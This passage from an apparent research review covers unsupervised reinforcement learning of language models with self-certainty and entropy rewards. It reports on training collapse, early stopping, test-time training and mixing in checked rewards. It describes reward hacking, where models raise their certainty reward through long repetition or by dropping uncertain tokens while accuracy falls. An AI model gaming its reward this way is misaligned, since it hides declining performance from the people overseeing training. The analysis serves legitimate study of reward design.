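With a limit of 16,000 tokens, even random rewards gave the small model a higher LiveCodeBench score (15.2%) than the best certainty reward (14.5%). Qwen3-4B was an exception. It scored 41.5% with self-certainty and 34.6% with GRPO, and self-certainty kept its lead until training ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two methods scored the same. The researchers attribute the exception to the model's size, but a 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much as the smallest model did.

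### Why an entropy penalty can make answers longer

The rewards here average the penalty over tokens, so an extra token raises the reward whenever its entropy is below the average so far. If the penalties were summed instead, they should encourage the model to stop early, as per-token penalties did in distillation.

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and a total entropy of 150 nats, an average of 0.30 nats per token. If the model adds 7,500 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats each, the total rises to 225 nats but the average falls to 0.028. A penalty on the average would therefore reward the repetition, while a penalty on the total would discourage it.

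The model can also lower the average by leaving out its most uncertain tokens. If 50 of the original 500 tokens have 2 nats of entropy each, removing them leaves 50 nats over 450 tokens, an average of 0.11. When those tokens introduce new lines of reasoning, the text that follows them disappears too and the answer becomes short. Averaging therefore permits both kinds of collapse, and which one occurs probably depends on whether the model first produces repetition or a brief stock answer.

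Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for the summed log probability of its answer, and it soon wrote very short answers. When they rewarded a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for the average log probability, it wrote overly long ones. Accuracy suffered in both cases. A study by He and colleagues found the same contrast on a single model. A reward for the probability of the whole answer shortened answers, while two averaged entropy rewards led to repetition.

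### Stopping early

Since accuracy usually rises before it falls, a designer can stop training near the peak. But the peak is hard to find without an answer key, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. The right time to stop also varies widely. When He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting, under settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Careful tuning postponed collapse to about 1,000 steps in their longest run but did not prevent it.

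They propose using the collapse step to predict how much a model would gain from checked rewards, and say this needs no labels. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones, which requires the true answers to measure. In practice, a designer needs at least a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop.

Lu and colleagues try to make the peak last longer. Their method sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty and averages the values in several windows along this ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it wins enough of these windows against at least three quarters of the other answers. The update excludes answers too short to fill the windows, which also blocks one route to collapse.

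On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method finished with an average of 39.2% over 12 tests, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint and 36.1% for GRPO with correct answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, accuracy fell from 46.6% at the best checkpoint to 45.3% at the end. The reward still depends only on certainty, so it cannot reveal an error that the model makes with confidence throughout.

### Small datasets and test-time training

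Training on few problems seems safer. He et al. trained with majority voting for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. After training on 32 problems, the model had moved only about half as far from its original distribution as after training on 512. They suggest that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour.

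This favours test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. When a model trained with majority voting on 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and its scores on a second competition also improved. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong.

The results for code are weaker. Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench itself. Answers stayed long until about step 70 and then shrank. Accuracy dropped from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward and held at about 14% with token entropy. This does not contradict the study in which training stayed stable under majority voting, because the stable runs used smaller training sets and a different reward.

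### Adding checked rewards, and changing the task

Combining self-certainty with checked rewards has given uneven results. When Zhao and colleagues gave the two equal weight, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% from checked rewards alone. Using them in sequence worked better, as one pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with checked rewards reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with checked rewards.

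For code, accuracy depended on when training switched to GRPO. Jin, Zhao and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and continued training them with GRPO for 40 steps. Switching at step 50 gave 15.1% accuracy, about the same as GRPO from scratch. Switching at step 105, after the model's entropy had collapsed, gave only 12.0%. A model trained on token entropy recovered much better, reaching 14.8% after a switch at step 105. Switching early can therefore reduce the number of test cases needed, but it did not raise final accuracy.

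*R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives entropy a smaller role. It uses checked rewards where possible, and uses entropy only when every answer to a problem has failed and some were cut off at the length limit. It then ranks the cut-off answers, favouring those with high entropy at their most uncertain tokens but low entropy overall. This gives the model something to learn from when all the checked rewards are equal, and it penalises answers that are certain at every token.

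The switch to GRPO is also the closest test of how these models adapt, because the reward changed while they kept learning. Zhao and colleagues instead changed the training subject, using self-certainty to train Qwen2.5-3B on programming and then on maths. The model reached 64.4% on MATH500, against 61.2% for maths training alone, although it had also trained for longer. Other tests measured transfer without further learning. In the code study, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105 of training with one certainty reward. None of these experiments changed the rules of a task partway through training and measured how long the model took to recover.
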